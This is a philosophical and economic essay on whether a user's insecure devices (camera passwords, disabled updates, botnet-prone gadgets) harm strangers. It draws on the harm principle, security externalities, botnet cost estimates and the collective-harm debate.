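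The premise about ownership is true in most of the requests, although an employer may own the laptop, and the user of the bandwidth-sharing app probably has the connection under a contract with an internet provider. But owning a device gives the user less authority than the argument requires. Feinberg counted the use of belongings as part of a person's territory, and said that landowners alone decide what happens on their land, subject to emergencies and their neighbors' comparable rights. The owner of a distant website has comparable rights, so although owning the camera entitles the user to point it at the dog, it gives the user no authority over someone else's server.

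Whether users accept the risk depends on what they know. The owner of the offline computer probably understands that malware could destroy the files on it. The laptop's owner may know that old software is less safe without knowing why. Someone who unknowingly buys an infected streaming box has not accepted the infection. Saunders discusses whether consenting to something means consenting to everything that follows from it, and suggests that Mill may have meant only the consequences the person knows about. If so, a user who agrees to share a connection without knowing that a stranger's traffic could reach other devices in the house has not accepted that risk.

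Even a fully informed user can accept only their own share of the risk. This is easy to overlook because owning a device, accepting a risk to oneself and having the consent of others often go together. But one can occur without another. An employee can accept the loss of personal files on a laptop that belongs to the company. The buyer of an infected box owns it without having accepted the infection. A user of the bandwidth-sharing app who has read all the terms may own the phone and accept the risk to it, but still lacks the consent of anyone the app's customers defraud.

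The premise that nobody else is at definite risk is false for the camera but true for the offline computer, as long as nobody carries a USB drive between that computer and a connected machine. The bandwidth-sharing app will certainly send strangers' traffic through the user's connection, but that traffic may not include anything criminal. The streaming box is a serious risk to others if it is infected and may pose no risk if it is clean, but the user usually can't tell whether it is infected. The laptop is the hardest case, because the premise may be true if the user still installs updates by hand and false if the user never does.

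In Feinberg's essay *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, the harm principle covers "unreasonable risk of harm" to others. Whether a risk is reasonable presumably depends on what the user gains as well as on the chance of harm. Leaving the factory password on the camera saves the user only a minute or two, so even a small risk to strangers is unreasonable. A user who needs an old program that every update breaks has a much better reason to turn updates off.

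If the premise about definite risk is false, the argument for leniency fails, but that does not show that interference is right. Mill wrote that once conduct harms other people's interests, the question whether interfering would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion". Interference may still do more harm than good, or do no good. If only one of the other two premises is false, strangers gain no claim. The employer who owns the laptop does, and a user who has misunderstood the risk has a good reason to want a warning. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about definite risk.

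### What the user's ignorance changes

Mill imagined someone about to step onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. Others may hold the person back long enough to give a warning, but a person who understands the danger and still wants to cross must be free to do so. Saunders's explanation is that people who don't know about a danger have not consented to it, while those who know and go ahead usually have.

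The camera's owner is like the person at the bridge as far as the living room is concerned. If the assistant explains that strangers could watch through the camera and the user doesn't mind, the user has accepted that risk, and Mill and Feinberg would both leave the matter there. But telling the user about botnets doesn't mean that the other people at risk have accepted the danger. They face the same danger whether or not the user knows about it, and a user who knows and goes ahead has chosen to endanger them without their consent.

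Ignorance therefore affects how much the user is to blame, but has much less effect on whether there is something to prevent. Feinberg's definition of harm can obscure this, because if ignorance excuses the camera's owner, the definition implies that the owner has not harmed anyone, even though the website is still offline. That definition suits a theory of criminal law, which has to decide whom to punish. An assistant deciding whether to mention the password is not punishing anybody, so it should consider the risk itself. It may also know about botnets when the user doesn't, and then it doesn't have the user's excuse.

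Saunders suggests that people who are to blame for not knowing about a danger to themselves could perhaps be treated as if they had consented to it. This might apply to someone who has dismissed the same security warning a dozen times, but hardly to someone who bought a certified streaming box that turned out to be infected. Neither case makes a difference to the strangers, because they were not careless.

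### Whether harm to others still settles anything

If a small chance of harm to a stranger is enough to make an act other-regarding, the user can decide almost nothing alone. Harcourt argued in 1999 that this had already happened in American debates about vice. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighborhoods voted to close their liquor stores, bars and lounges. Mayor Richard Daley, whose plan to revitalize neighborhoods included the closures, talked about home values and the quality of life, whereas campaigners a century earlier might have called drinking a sin. Harcourt found similar changes in debates over pornography, panhandling, drugs and gay bathhouses.

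He thought the harm principle could no longer settle disputes because claims of harm had become "so pervasive that the harm principle has become meaningless". Mill and Feinberg had used it to rule out interference with conduct that harmed nobody else. Once campaigners could plausibly claim that nearly any conduct caused harm, the principle ruled out very little interference. Disputes were then about which harms were worse, and the principle gave no way to compare them.

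Someone could similarly object to the offline computer because a USB drive might one day carry malware out of it, or because its owner might lose a tax record and cost the public money. Mill encountered this kind of reasoning from the secretary of a temperance society, who complained that the liquor trade destroyed "my primary right of security" by creating disorder. Mill replied that such a right would amount to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they should. A right to have everyone on the internet maintain their laptops well would come close to that.

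The natural reply is to set thresholds, so that a claim of harm counts only if the harm is likely, large and direct enough. Mill's "definite risk" already works this way, and Harcourt acknowledges that Feinberg excluded minor harms and discussed how to treat probability and add up harms. Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, points out that philosophers have defended many harm principles and that many objections apply to only some of them. Harcourt's objection is strongest against a principle that any non-trivial harm can satisfy, and much weaker against one with thresholds.

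Even rough thresholds separate some of the five requests. The offline computer falls below any sensible threshold of likelihood, because several unlikely things would have to happen before it hurt anyone. The camera is well above it, because criminals are already looking for cameras like it. The size and directness of the harm are harder to judge, because each device adds little to an attack and a criminal has to take it over first. The bandwidth-sharing app's link to harm is more direct than the camera's in one respect, because the app relays strangers' traffic without anyone having to break in.

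Harcourt has a good answer to part of this reply, which is that the idea of harm alone doesn't set the thresholds. He argues that other values had always limited what counted as harm: human self-development for Mill, and respect for persons for Feinberg. Feinberg conceded that a legislator comparing serious harms must in the end rely on "his own fallible judgment". Holtug (2002) argues in *The Harm Principle* that none of the conceptions of harm he considers makes the principle plausible.

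This matters more for a philosophical theory than for an assistant's policy. A policy can base its thresholds on several values, including the user's convenience and the safety of strangers, without deriving them all from harm. Applying it to the laptop will still take judgment. Harcourt thought the collapse might prove useful, because people who have to say exactly what the harm is may choose narrower remedies than a ban. In the camera request, most of the danger to strangers comes from the factory password, and the user can watch the dog just as well after changing it.

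## Externalities in computer security

Harcourt complained that the idea of harm gives no way to compare one harm with another. Economists compare costs routinely, so their work on computer security is useful for weighing a user's convenience against a risk to strangers. They usually start by asking whether the person who makes a choice also bears its costs.

### What counts as an externality

Externalities are side effects on other people that the person making a choice neither pays for nor gets paid for. They are sometimes tiny but can become a problem when large, as Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?* Dahlman, in *The Problem of Externality*, describes an externality as a gap between private cost, which the person choosing bears, and social cost, which includes what everyone else bears. Externalities can also be good. When the laptop's owner installs an update, strangers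 become slightly safer and pay nothing for it.

An externality differs from a harm in Feinberg's sense, which requires that someone be wronged. A driver who joins a busy road at rush hour delays everyone behind, which is an externality, but does not wrong them. A criminal who scans the internet for cameras and finds none has done something wrong but caused no loss, so there is no externality. If the owner of a camera used to attack a website had to repay the site's full loss, the externality would disappear, even though the site would still have gone offline.

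Influencing someone's choice does not by itself impose an externality on them. Suppose a user turns off updates, and a sibling hears about it, does the same and loses some files. The first user influenced the sibling, but the sibling made the choice and suffered the loss.

What counts as an externality depends partly on people's legal rights and obligations, as van Eeten and Bauer (2008) point out in *Economics of Malware*, an OECD working paper. If the law made camera owners pay for attacks made through their cameras, the externality would be smaller. Calling a cost an externality therefore does not show that the person whose choice caused it ought to have paid it. Van Eeten and Bauer also distinguish direct effects on other people from effects that work through prices, and the damage from insecure devices is mostly direct.

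Many of these externalities are hidden, meaning the person making the choice does not know about them or cannot observe them. Most owners of infected streaming boxes are in this position.

### Pollution and congestion

*The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore's review of the field, compares insecure machines to air pollution and traffic congestion, because people who connect such machines to the internet do not bear the full consequences. It cites the economist Hal Varian's observation in 2000 that a sensible consumer might pay $20 to stop a virus from destroying a hard disk, but might not pay $20 to stop an attack on someone else. A typical virus at the time attacked the website of a company like Microsoft, so people spent less on protection than they might have. Botnets still work this way, as *Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2012) pointed out.

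Pollution is a better comparison for the insecure camera than congestion is, because drivers in a traffic jam lose time themselves, while the camera's owner usually notices nothing. Unlike a factory's smoke, though, the camera does no damage until a criminal takes it over. That difference may matter a great deal for blame, but the cost is still an externality because the website's owner bears it.

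Anderson and Moore also have some evidence that people take less care when someone else pays. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks could usually insist that their cash machines were secure and that the customer was mistaken or lying. Yet the British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew that complaints would not be taken seriously. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two countries' banks differ in many other ways.

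### Home users and what they don't know

In 2007, Van Eeten and Bauer conducted 41 interviews with 57 professionals from internet providers, banks, software companies and other organizations that have to deal with malware. They concluded that it is relatively rare for whoever makes a security decision to bear all its costs. More often, the costs fall on someone who can at least manage them. For example, many banks reimburse customers for online fraud, and banks control how secure their online services are.

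The worst cases are those in which the harm falls on people who can do little about it. Van Eeten and Bauer's most serious examples come from careless users, including home users, retailers and government bodies. They write that botnets have turned the security habits of home users into "a collective problem". The camera is such a case, since the owner of a distant website can't change the camera's password.

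Van Eeten and Bauer think the common explanation for this carelessness, that home users have no reason to secure their machines, is only partly right. A computer that lets in malware aimed at strangers also lets in malware that steals its owner's bank login, so owners have a strong selfish reason to protect it. Many of them don't know that. A security officer at a small internet provider said that 600 to 800 of its 400,000 customers, at most one in 500, had a security problem at any given time. The officer thought people ignored the danger because the odds seemed so low. Yet the providers found that customers often cooperated once someone explained that their computer was infected.

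Better information would not solve everything. One interviewee found that customers didn't pay for security software when it was optional. When the provider included it in the subscription, many still didn't install it. A consumer organization blamed the software for being too complicated for ordinary people to manage.

These interviews are old, and they record professionals' beliefs about home users, which may be unfair. They also can't show how large the losses were. But they describe two obstacles, ignorance and a lack of incentive, that call for different responses.

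### When a precaution is worth its cost

A short formula separates the two obstacles. Let *c* be the burden of a precaution on the owner, including money, time and annoyance, and let *p* be the amount by which it reduces the chance of infection. An infection causes a loss of *L* to the owner and *E* to strangers.

On average, the precaution saves the owner *pL*, so an owner who considers only their own interests will take it if *c* < *pL*. It saves everyone, including the owner, a total of *p*(*L* + *E*), so it is worthwhile for society if *c* < *p*(*L* + *E*). When *c* lies between those amounts, a self-interested owner will skip a precaution that is worthwhile for society. The two amounts differ by *pE*, the average loss that strangers suffer when the owner skips the precaution.

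Suppose keeping automatic updates on costs the laptop's owner $20 in interruptions and removes a 5% chance of an infection that would cost the owner $10. The updates save the owner only $0.50 on average, so the owner has no selfish reason to keep them on. For society, they are worthwhile if an infection costs more than $400 in total ($20 ÷ 0.05). The owner bears $10 of that, so strangers would have to lose more than $390 per infection.

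The answer depends heavily on the cost of the precaution. Changing the camera's password might cost only $1 of the owner's time. With the same invented figures for everything else, it is worthwhile if an infection costs strangers more than $10. If every update breaks a program the laptop's owner needs, so that keeping updates on costs $500, an infection would have to cost strangers more than $9,990 for updates to be worthwhile. For the offline computer, *E* is practically zero, so the two tests give the same result and the owner's choice is also the best one for society.

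Under the formula, a warning about the owner's own interests can be enough if the owner underestimates the loss from an infection. Suppose the laptop's owner expects to lose $10 but would really lose $500 because a criminal could get into the owner's bank account. The precaution then saves the owner $25 on average and costs $20, so a well-informed owner would take it even without caring about strangers. If the loss really is $10, an honest account of the owner's own risk will not change a selfish owner's mind. The owner would have to care about strangers, or someone would have to make the precaution cheaper or make the owner pay for the damage.

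Whether a precaution passes the social test doesn't settle whether the owner ought to take it. The formula gives a dollar lost by a stranger the same weight as a dollar of the owner's inconvenience. Suppose an infection costs strangers $300. The precaution then saves $15.50 on average, which is less than its cost of $20, so society does better without it. But a stranger who loses the $300 never agreed to bear that risk to spare the owner some interruptions, and may reasonably object. A precaution can also be worthwhile for society without being the owner's duty, for example if someone else could prevent the same loss more cheaply.

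### When the neighbors' precautions matter

On a shared network, the chance of infection depends on what other people do as well as what the owner does, but the formula counts only the owner. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) call this situation "interdependent security" in their paper of that name, which starts with airlines. An airline that carefully screens the bags it checks in can still load a bomb transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag from Malta that changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it.

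A similar problem arises on computer networks. Suppose two people each own a computer on the same network. An infection costs its victim 1,000, and a second infection does no further damage. An unprotected computer has a 0.2 chance of catching an infection directly from outside. If the neighbor's computer is unprotected, there is also a 0.2 chance of catching an infection from it. (In Kunreuther and Heal's computer version, the second chance can't exceed the first, because a computer has to catch an infection before it can pass one on.) Protection stops all direct infections but doesn't stop infections from the neighbor's computer.

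If the neighbor has protection, an owner who buys it avoids an average loss of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 200. If the neighbor is unprotected, the owner has a 0.2 chance of suffering the loss even with protection. Protection then helps only in the other 80% of cases, so it is worth 0.8 × 200 = 160.

At a price of 180, the best choice depends on the neighbor. The table gives one owner's average cost, including the price of protection.

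| | Neighbor protects | Neighbor does not protect |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner protects** | 180 | 380 |
| **Owner does not protect** | 200 | 360 |

An owner whose neighbor protects does better by protecting too, at a cost of 180 instead of 200. If the neighbor doesn't protect, the owner saves 20 by not protecting either. It is therefore stable for both to protect or for neither to, because neither owner can gain by changing course alone. Economists call such an outcome a Nash equilibrium. Each owner pays 180 if both protect and loses 360 on average if neither does, so the two can end up paying twice as much just because each expects the other not to protect.

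In Kunreuther and Heal's own example, the chance of infection from the neighbor is 0.1 and protection costs 185. Both outcomes are stable at prices between 180 and 200, a narrower range than the 160 to 200 above. The average cost is 185 if both neighbors protect themselves and 280 if neither does. The more easily infections spread between neighbors, the wider the range of prices at which both outcomes are stable.

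At these prices the owners have no real conflict of interest. If one credibly promises to buy protection, the other will want it too. At a price of 250 their interests do conflict, because each prefers not to buy protection even when certain that the other will, so a promise no longer helps. Yet both would be better off if both bought it, since 250 is less than 360. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which the choices that are best for each person separately leave everyone worse off.

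The incentive to protect a computer falls quickly as the number of unprotected neighbors grows. With ten such neighbors, each with an independent 0.2 chance of passing on an infection, an owner has only about an 11% chance of avoiding infection from all of them. Protection is then worth roughly 21 instead of 200, and its value approaches zero with more neighbors. The incentive falls much less for airlines, because a bomb can destroy only one plane, while a virus can damage every computer it reaches.

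This model fits a home network fairly well, because care with other devices protected a household less if it also owned one of the television boxes that let Kimwolf in. It does not fit a camera's owner and a distant website. In the model, everyone is both a possible source of infection and a possible victim, so people have a selfish reason to be careful once their neighbors are. A website's better defenses give the camera's owner no such reason. Any harm runs in one direction, from the camera to the website, as in the simple formula.

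People on a real network also differ in how much they have to lose. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extended the analysis to such cases and gave conditions for tipping, in which the rest follow once a few people decide to protect themselves. A campaign that persuades the right few people could therefore lead many others to protect themselves too, at least where everyone shares the danger.

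### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Some people excuse their own insecure device by pointing out that millions of others are just as insecure. Whether that is a good excuse depends on how individual precautions combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* compares three possibilities, using a city's defenses as an example. If a wall's strength depends on its builders' combined work, security depends on total effort. If attackers can climb over the lowest section, security depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, security depends on the best shot.

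DDoS attacks are closest to the total-effort case, because each secured device reduces the traffic that criminals can send. The reduction may be minute, but it doesn't depend on other owners being careful, so the insecurity of everyone else's cameras is a poor excuse for keeping the factory password on one's own.

Malware that spreads inside a home or office is closer to the weakest-link case, since one careless purchase can let it reach every other device. Users there have a better excuse for not securing a laptop, because doing so does little for the network if the television box stays infected. A worm spreading across the whole internet is a mixed case. One machine may be enough to start it, but how far it spreads depends on how many others are vulnerable.

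The best-shot case applies to some defenses against DDoS attacks. If a website uses a filtering service that can absorb the whole attack, the carelessness of thousands of camera owners hardly affects that site.

Varian then asks how much effort people choose when each considers only their own costs and benefits. In the total-effort case, a person keeps adding effort until a little more would cost as much as it is worth to them. If people differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides, enjoying the result without contributing. The total is always too low, because the person doing the work ignores the benefit to others. If everyone is identical, adding people raises the amount of effort that would be best for society but not the amount they provide.

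The work of preventing attacks may also fall to the wrong person. A website's owner cares far more about attacks on the site than a camera's owner does, and so pays for protection, even if the camera's owner could prevent part of the problem more easily. It isn't obvious, though, that relying on camera owners would take less effort overall. If one minute per device had been enough to secure the 500,000 or more devices behind the attack on Microsoft, the work would have taken over 8,300 hours. That is a lot of work to protect one company that can block the attack itself. It is much easier to justify given that Aisuru's operators issued more than 200,000 attack commands, and a secured device can't be used for any of them.

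In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person. If precautions bring everyone the same burden and benefit, the group can reach the level of care that is best for society, but it may also get stuck at a lower one. If the burden differs between people, adding people makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds precautions very burdensome. Adding people makes a total-effort system more reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds precautions easy.

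Varian's total-effort result offers limited reassurance about DDoS attacks because it assumes that everyone values the system's success. A camera's owner may place no value on a stranger's website. Millions of such owners increase the number of devices but not the number of people who want to protect the site.

### Incentives to install updates

The laptop request concerns software updates, a precaution many people skip even when the danger is real. Microsoft released an update for a serious flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack hit more than 200,000 computers without the update (August, Dao and Kim, 2018, *Market Segmentation and Software Security*). A month after that, the NotPetya attack spread through the same flaw.

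August and Tunca (2006), in *Network Software Security and User Incentives*, compared forcing everyone to install updates with three alternatives: leaving the choice to users, paying a rebate to those who update, and taxing the use of the software. In their model, updating costs users something, and those who don't update make the network less safe for others.

For commercial software, the best policy was to let users decide whether to update if either the security risk or the cost of updating was low. If both were high, a rebate was best, both for society and for the software company's profits. For free software, a tax on use was usually best, but a rebate was better if both the risk and the cost were low. Compulsory updates were never the best policy. In an earlier version of the work, Tunca and August (2004) found that compulsory updates generally reduced both profits and social welfare.

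The reason is that some people value a program only a little more than it costs them. If they also have to update it, they stop using it and lose its benefit. Tunca explained in Government Technology's *Using Software Security Patches* that mandates turn users away. He thought the most practical solution for a software company was to make updates easier and more reliable. This lowers *c* in the formula, which helps whether or not the owner cares about strangers.

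These results somewhat support leniency about the laptop, but less than they might seem to. An assistant that declines to turn off updates doesn't force anyone to give up a computer, so the main objection to mandates hardly applies. The models also leave out some of the people at risk. In the later model by August, Dao and Kim, only users who skip updates can suffer an attack. It doesn't count the harm to a website that a botnet of those users' computers knocks offline, although the paper's introduction mentions such attacks.

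In the later model, the chance of attack rises with the number of computers that lack the update, while updated computers are safe. Each person who updates therefore makes it a little safer for everyone else not to. Kunreuther and Heal's computer model has the opposite result, because a careful neighbor makes one's own protection more worthwhile. The results differ because the later model assumes that a precaution works wherever the attack comes from, as an update that closes a known flaw does, while Kunreuther and Heal assume that protection fails against infections from inside the network. The first assumption is probably closer to the laptop request. If so, a user who sees everyone else updating has a slightly better selfish reason to stop.

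August, Dao and Kim studied a way to change that reason, which August, August and Shin had proposed in *Designing User Incentives for Cybersecurity* (2014). Software companies would sell a cheaper version that always updates itself and a more expensive one that lets the buyer refuse updates. The extra charge would be "the price to cause additional security risk" to others. August, August and Shin compare this to rules that make parents immunize children before they start school, but call their own proposal milder because nobody loses the right to refuse. In the 2018 model, the right prices could make software both safer and more profitable. But this pricing could also leave society worse off, for instance if automatic updates cost users little, because the company may set prices that leave it serving fewer people.

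Such a fee would give the laptop's owner a reason to think about strangers, but it would not compensate those strangers. The software company would keep the money, and a website owner who was later attacked would still not have consented to the attack.

### Attackers who adapt

Kunreuther and Heal treat the chances of infection as fixed, and August, Dao and Kim leave out attackers who plan around people's defenses. But real criminals look for whatever is easiest to attack. Moore and Anderson describe a gang that ran fake bank websites and began registering addresses in Hong Kong in March 2007. When the authorities there got better at removing the sites, the gang moved to Chinese addresses in May. In both places, the fake sites lasted much longer in the first month than later.

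Moore and Anderson discuss a variation on Varian's analysis, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in which attackers harm only the least protected people. The best outcome for the group can then be to leave a few "sacrificial lambs" for the attackers. If criminals choose devices this way, securing one camera may only send them to the next. Leaving some devices unprotected might be tolerable if only their owners suffered the damage, but with botnets, criminals use the least protected devices against other people.

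When criminals adapt, a precaution benefits strangers by less than the *pE* in the formula, but probably by more than zero. August, August and Shin expect that if more people installed updates, criminals would spend more time searching for flaws that nobody has fixed yet. They note that criminals could already do this and mostly choose not to, which suggests that it takes more resources for the same return. Varian reaches a similar conclusion in a brief analysis of a single attacker and defender. If defense is cheap enough relative to what the defender stands to lose, the attacker gives up. Otherwise the defender has to make the greatest possible effort, and the attacker keeps going. A camera's owner has so little at stake that this contest may favor the criminal even though changing the password is easy.

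The models also tend to assume that people know the risks. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, everyone has perfect information about the risk and the cost of protection, which is far from what van Eeten and Bauer heard about home users. Moore and Anderson argue that uncertainty can explain weak security as well as externalities can. They cite a model by Böhme and Moore in which a defender doesn't know which weakness criminals will attack first. That defender can sensibly wait to see what they attack and then fix it. A company that loses money in each attack can learn this way, but the owner of an infected streaming box can't, because the box still plays films and the damage happens on someone else's website.

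## How much difference one device makes

Judging a precaution with the cost formula requires an estimate of *E*, the loss that an infection causes to strangers. Good estimates are scarce. The best-documented case is probably the 2016 Mirai attack on the Krebs on Security site, because there are estimates of what it cost the attacker, the device owners and the company defending the site.

### The cost of one attack

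In a 2018 project called rIoT, Kim Fong, Kurt Hepler, Rohit Raghavan and Peter Rowland, of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated what the attack cost the owners of the devices used in it. They bought several devices to infect with Mirai, but only a Samsung camera and a Dreambox video recorder were still vulnerable to it, according to The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins*. The infected recorder used less than 1% more electricity than usual, and the camera about 13% more. In half an hour the recorder used 3 megabytes of bandwidth and the camera just over 6.

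The researchers then applied their cost model to the attack, which lasted 77 hours and involved 24,000 devices, according to Packet Storm's *Mirai DDoS Attack Against KrebsOnSecurity Cost Device Owners $300,000*. The total was about $324,000, or $13.50 per device. Nearly all of that was for bandwidth, which *Consumer, Commercial and Industrial IoT (In)Security* (2021) puts at $4,207.03 an hour. Over 77 hours, that leaves about $32 for electricity across all 24,000 devices.

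Even $13.50 is probably too high an estimate of the device owner's cost. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) pointed out that most people with fast connections pay a flat fee, so the extra traffic would add nothing to their bills. The researchers agreed that the cost might never appear on a bill, but expected internet providers to pass it on eventually through higher fees. If they are right, the provider's other customers pay some of the $13.50, and that share is also an externality.

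The attacker paid a few hundred dollars to use the devices. Akamai had been protecting the site for free, but dropped it when the traffic began to cause trouble for paying customers. It later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars. Most victims lose far less. KrebsOnSecurity cites a 2018 report by Netscout Arbor, which also sells protection, in which 56% of organizations put the financial impact of DDoS attacks in the previous year at between $10,000 and $100,000.

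Companies that sell protection have a reason to make attacks sound expensive, but some losses are easy to miss. *DDoS Attacks in Cloud Computing* (2015) lists damage to the victim's reputation, failures in other services that depend on the victim's, and charges for computing capacity that a cloud system adds automatically during an attack. All these sources are old, and the largest attacks have since grown about fiftyfold, so the figures are only a rough guide.

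A loss of $10,000 divided equally among 24,000 devices comes to 42 cents each, and a loss of $100,000 comes to about $4. If defending the site had cost $2 million, each device's share would have been $83. But a hijacked device can take part in many attacks. If Aisuru's 200,000 or more attack commands did an average of $1,000 of damage each, which is only a guess, the total would be at least $200 million, or $100 for each of two million devices.

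### Counting the devices

Any per-device figure depends on the number of devices, which is hard to count. In October 2016 a Mirai attack hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to websites. Early official statements mentioned tens of millions of internet addresses, but Dyn later put the number of devices at about 100,000, according to Bitdefender's *DNS DDoS attacks caused by 100,000 Mirai-infected devices* (2016). The confusion was partly due to a "retry storm", in which repeated requests made the attack look bigger.

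The record attack of November 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second. If two million devices took part, each sent about 16 megabits per second; if one million did, about 31; and if four million did, about 8. The devices in the 2016 attack each sent about 26 megabits per second at the peak. So attacks have probably grown mainly because criminals control more devices, with each device sending about as much as before.

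Without one of those two million devices, the record attack would have peaked at 31.39998 terabits per second instead of 31.4, a difference no victim could notice. One device matters much more against a small target. Seven devices sending 16 megabits per second each can send more than 100 megabits per second in total, which may be enough to overwhelm a website.

### Spare devices

However, criminals rarely have to rely on only seven devices. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that Mirai had infected over 600,000 at its peak. Its operators rented the attacker only about 4% of them. An owner could therefore argue that the site would have gone down even with a better password on their device, because the operators would have used another camera.

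The philosopher Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) gives a well-known answer to arguments like this. It defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, against the objection that consequentialists seem unable to object to an act that changes nothing, even if the results are terrible when many people do the same.

Kagan's main example is buying a chicken. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases don't trigger an order, but a shopper who doesn't know how many others will buy a chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering one. If that happens, 25 more chickens suffer on a factory farm. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered chickens one at a time. This holds for any crate size, because a larger crate lowers the chance and raises the harm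 in the same proportion.

DDoS attacks can work in a similar way. Suppose a website fails if at least 20,000 devices attack it at once, the failure costs $100,000, and the number of other devices in the attack is equally likely to be anything from 10,000 to 29,999. Adding one camera brings the site down only if exactly 19,999 other devices take part, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance. The camera's expected harm is therefore $5, the same as its share if the $100,000 were divided equally among 20,000 devices.

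It makes no difference whether the camera joins first or last. If exactly 20,000 devices take part, removing any one of them would save the site, but if 20,001 take part, removing one would not.

### Budolfson's objection

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) replies that people often know they are far from a threshold. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print more only if he sold over 18,000. One more customer has almost no chance of pushing sales past that threshold, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero. Kagan's reasoning would suggest a much larger effect, an average of one extra shirt printed for each one bought.

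Budolfson thinks real supply chains are like this because shops and wholesalers always have some slack, which can be small as long as it is reliable. He makes the same point about electricity. Turning off the lights at home changes the load on a large grid so little that the power plants almost certainly produce as much as before.

Suppose the attackers in the website example always send at least 25,000 devices. The site then fails with or without the camera, so the camera's expected harm is zero. Kagan would accept that. He imagines a reliable caller who tells a shopper that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day. He agrees that consequentialists then have no objection to buying the 67th, unless the purchase has other effects, such as encouraging other people to buy chicken. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) also says that it is sensible to give up on cooperating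 when everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway, and that the others are at fault.

Kagan and Budolfson therefore disagree mostly about what people usually know. Knowing more can also raise the expected harm. If the number of other devices always fell between 19,500 and 20,499, the camera would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing down the site, and its expected harm would be $100 instead of $5.

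Budolfson is probably right about attacks on small, undefended websites. The 2016 attack was about 6,200 times as large as the 100 megabits per second that can be enough to overwhelm one, so one camera more or less would have made no difference. The effect of one device is harder to judge when the target is well defended. Akamai tolerated the traffic until it began to affect paying customers, so it would presumably have tolerated some smaller attack, but nobody outside the company knows how close the real one was to that limit.

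Some evidence also suggests that criminals don't have all the devices they want. Operators of copycat botnets compete for the same vulnerable machines, which they probably wouldn't do if extra machines were useless. An operator who sells attacks to many customers may sell slightly more with a larger botnet, even if no particular attack depends on any one camera.

The expected harm from one more device in a botnet is therefore probably lower than the average harm per device, but above zero. How much lower is unknown. If spare devices reduce it to a hundredth of the average, the guess of $100 becomes $1.

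### Harm by degrees

Kagan's calculation also requires a threshold, and some harms seem to grow too gradually to have one. The philosopher Julia Nefsky, the best-known critic of this part of the argument, adapts a case from Derek Parfit in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A thousand torturers each turn a dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference made by any single notch, but all thousand together cause excruciating pain.

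Kagan thinks this case is impossible. If someone asked the victim after each notch, "Are you in pain?", the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end. The answer must therefore change at some notch, and he argues that the victim must feel a difference there. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* refers back to her 2011 reply to Kagan for the point that a tiny increase in something that causes harm need not increase the harm itself, so the electric current can rise without the pain getting any worse.

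In *Making a vague difference* (2024), Gunnemyr thinks Nefsky found serious flaws in Kagan's argument but did not show that its conclusion is false. He argues that the leading theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case. Richard Yetter Chappell thinks it hardly matters whether there is a threshold. In *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), he wrote that either many contributions each do a little harm or a few of them trigger a lot, and the expected harm is much the same.

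This dispute probably matters less for botnets than for pain. An overloaded network discards individual pieces of data, and a visitor waiting for a slow page gives up at some particular moment. Those are real thresholds, even if nobody can see them. The more serious problem for botnets is Budolfson's, that most attacks may be far from any threshold one device could affect. Chappell reports in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) that Nefsky also uses Budolfson's argument about slack to question appeals to expected value.

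Nefsky has another objection, which applies even if Kagan's calculation is right. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who hardly ever drives but occasionally takes an old car to the woods to hike. If the two trips produce the same emissions and give the same pleasure, they have the same expected value. By Kagan's calculation, then, either both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky finds both results implausible, because Lavish seems to be doing something wrong and Green doesn't.

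Households with insecure devices can differ in the same way. One may own twenty neglected gadgets, while another looks after everything except one old laptop. If each device adds the same expected harm and takes the same effort and money to secure, the calculation gives the same answer for the laptop as for each of the twenty gadgets. That seems acceptable for a factory password, because two minutes to change one is little to ask even of the careful household. It seems harsher if securing the laptop means buying a new one.

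### Accumulative harm

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg called damage of this kind accumulative harm. It arises from many small contributions, none of them harmful or noticeable alone. His main example was pollution, where the exhaust of a million cars does harm even though one car's exhaust does not. Since nobody wants to ban every car, he thought lawmakers had to decide how much pollution to allow and how to divide the allowance fairly. Someone who exceeds their share then does wrong, even if their exhaust is harmless by itself.

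This approach avoids having to prove that one camera brought down a website, but it is harder to apply to insecure devices because there may be no agreed share to exceed. A driver who fails an emissions test has broken a definite rule, while the owner of an old laptop might reasonably ask how many weeks without updates are too many. Factory passwords are an easier case because a rule against leaving them on cameras that anyone can reach would burden owners very little.

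Parfit proposed a more direct principle. He thought an act could be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Nefsky asks why an act that makes no difference should count as part of the set. One possible answer, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, is that people take part in a group's action when they intend to do their share of a joint project. That fits the people who run or rent a botnet, but not the camera's owner, who only wants to check on the dog.

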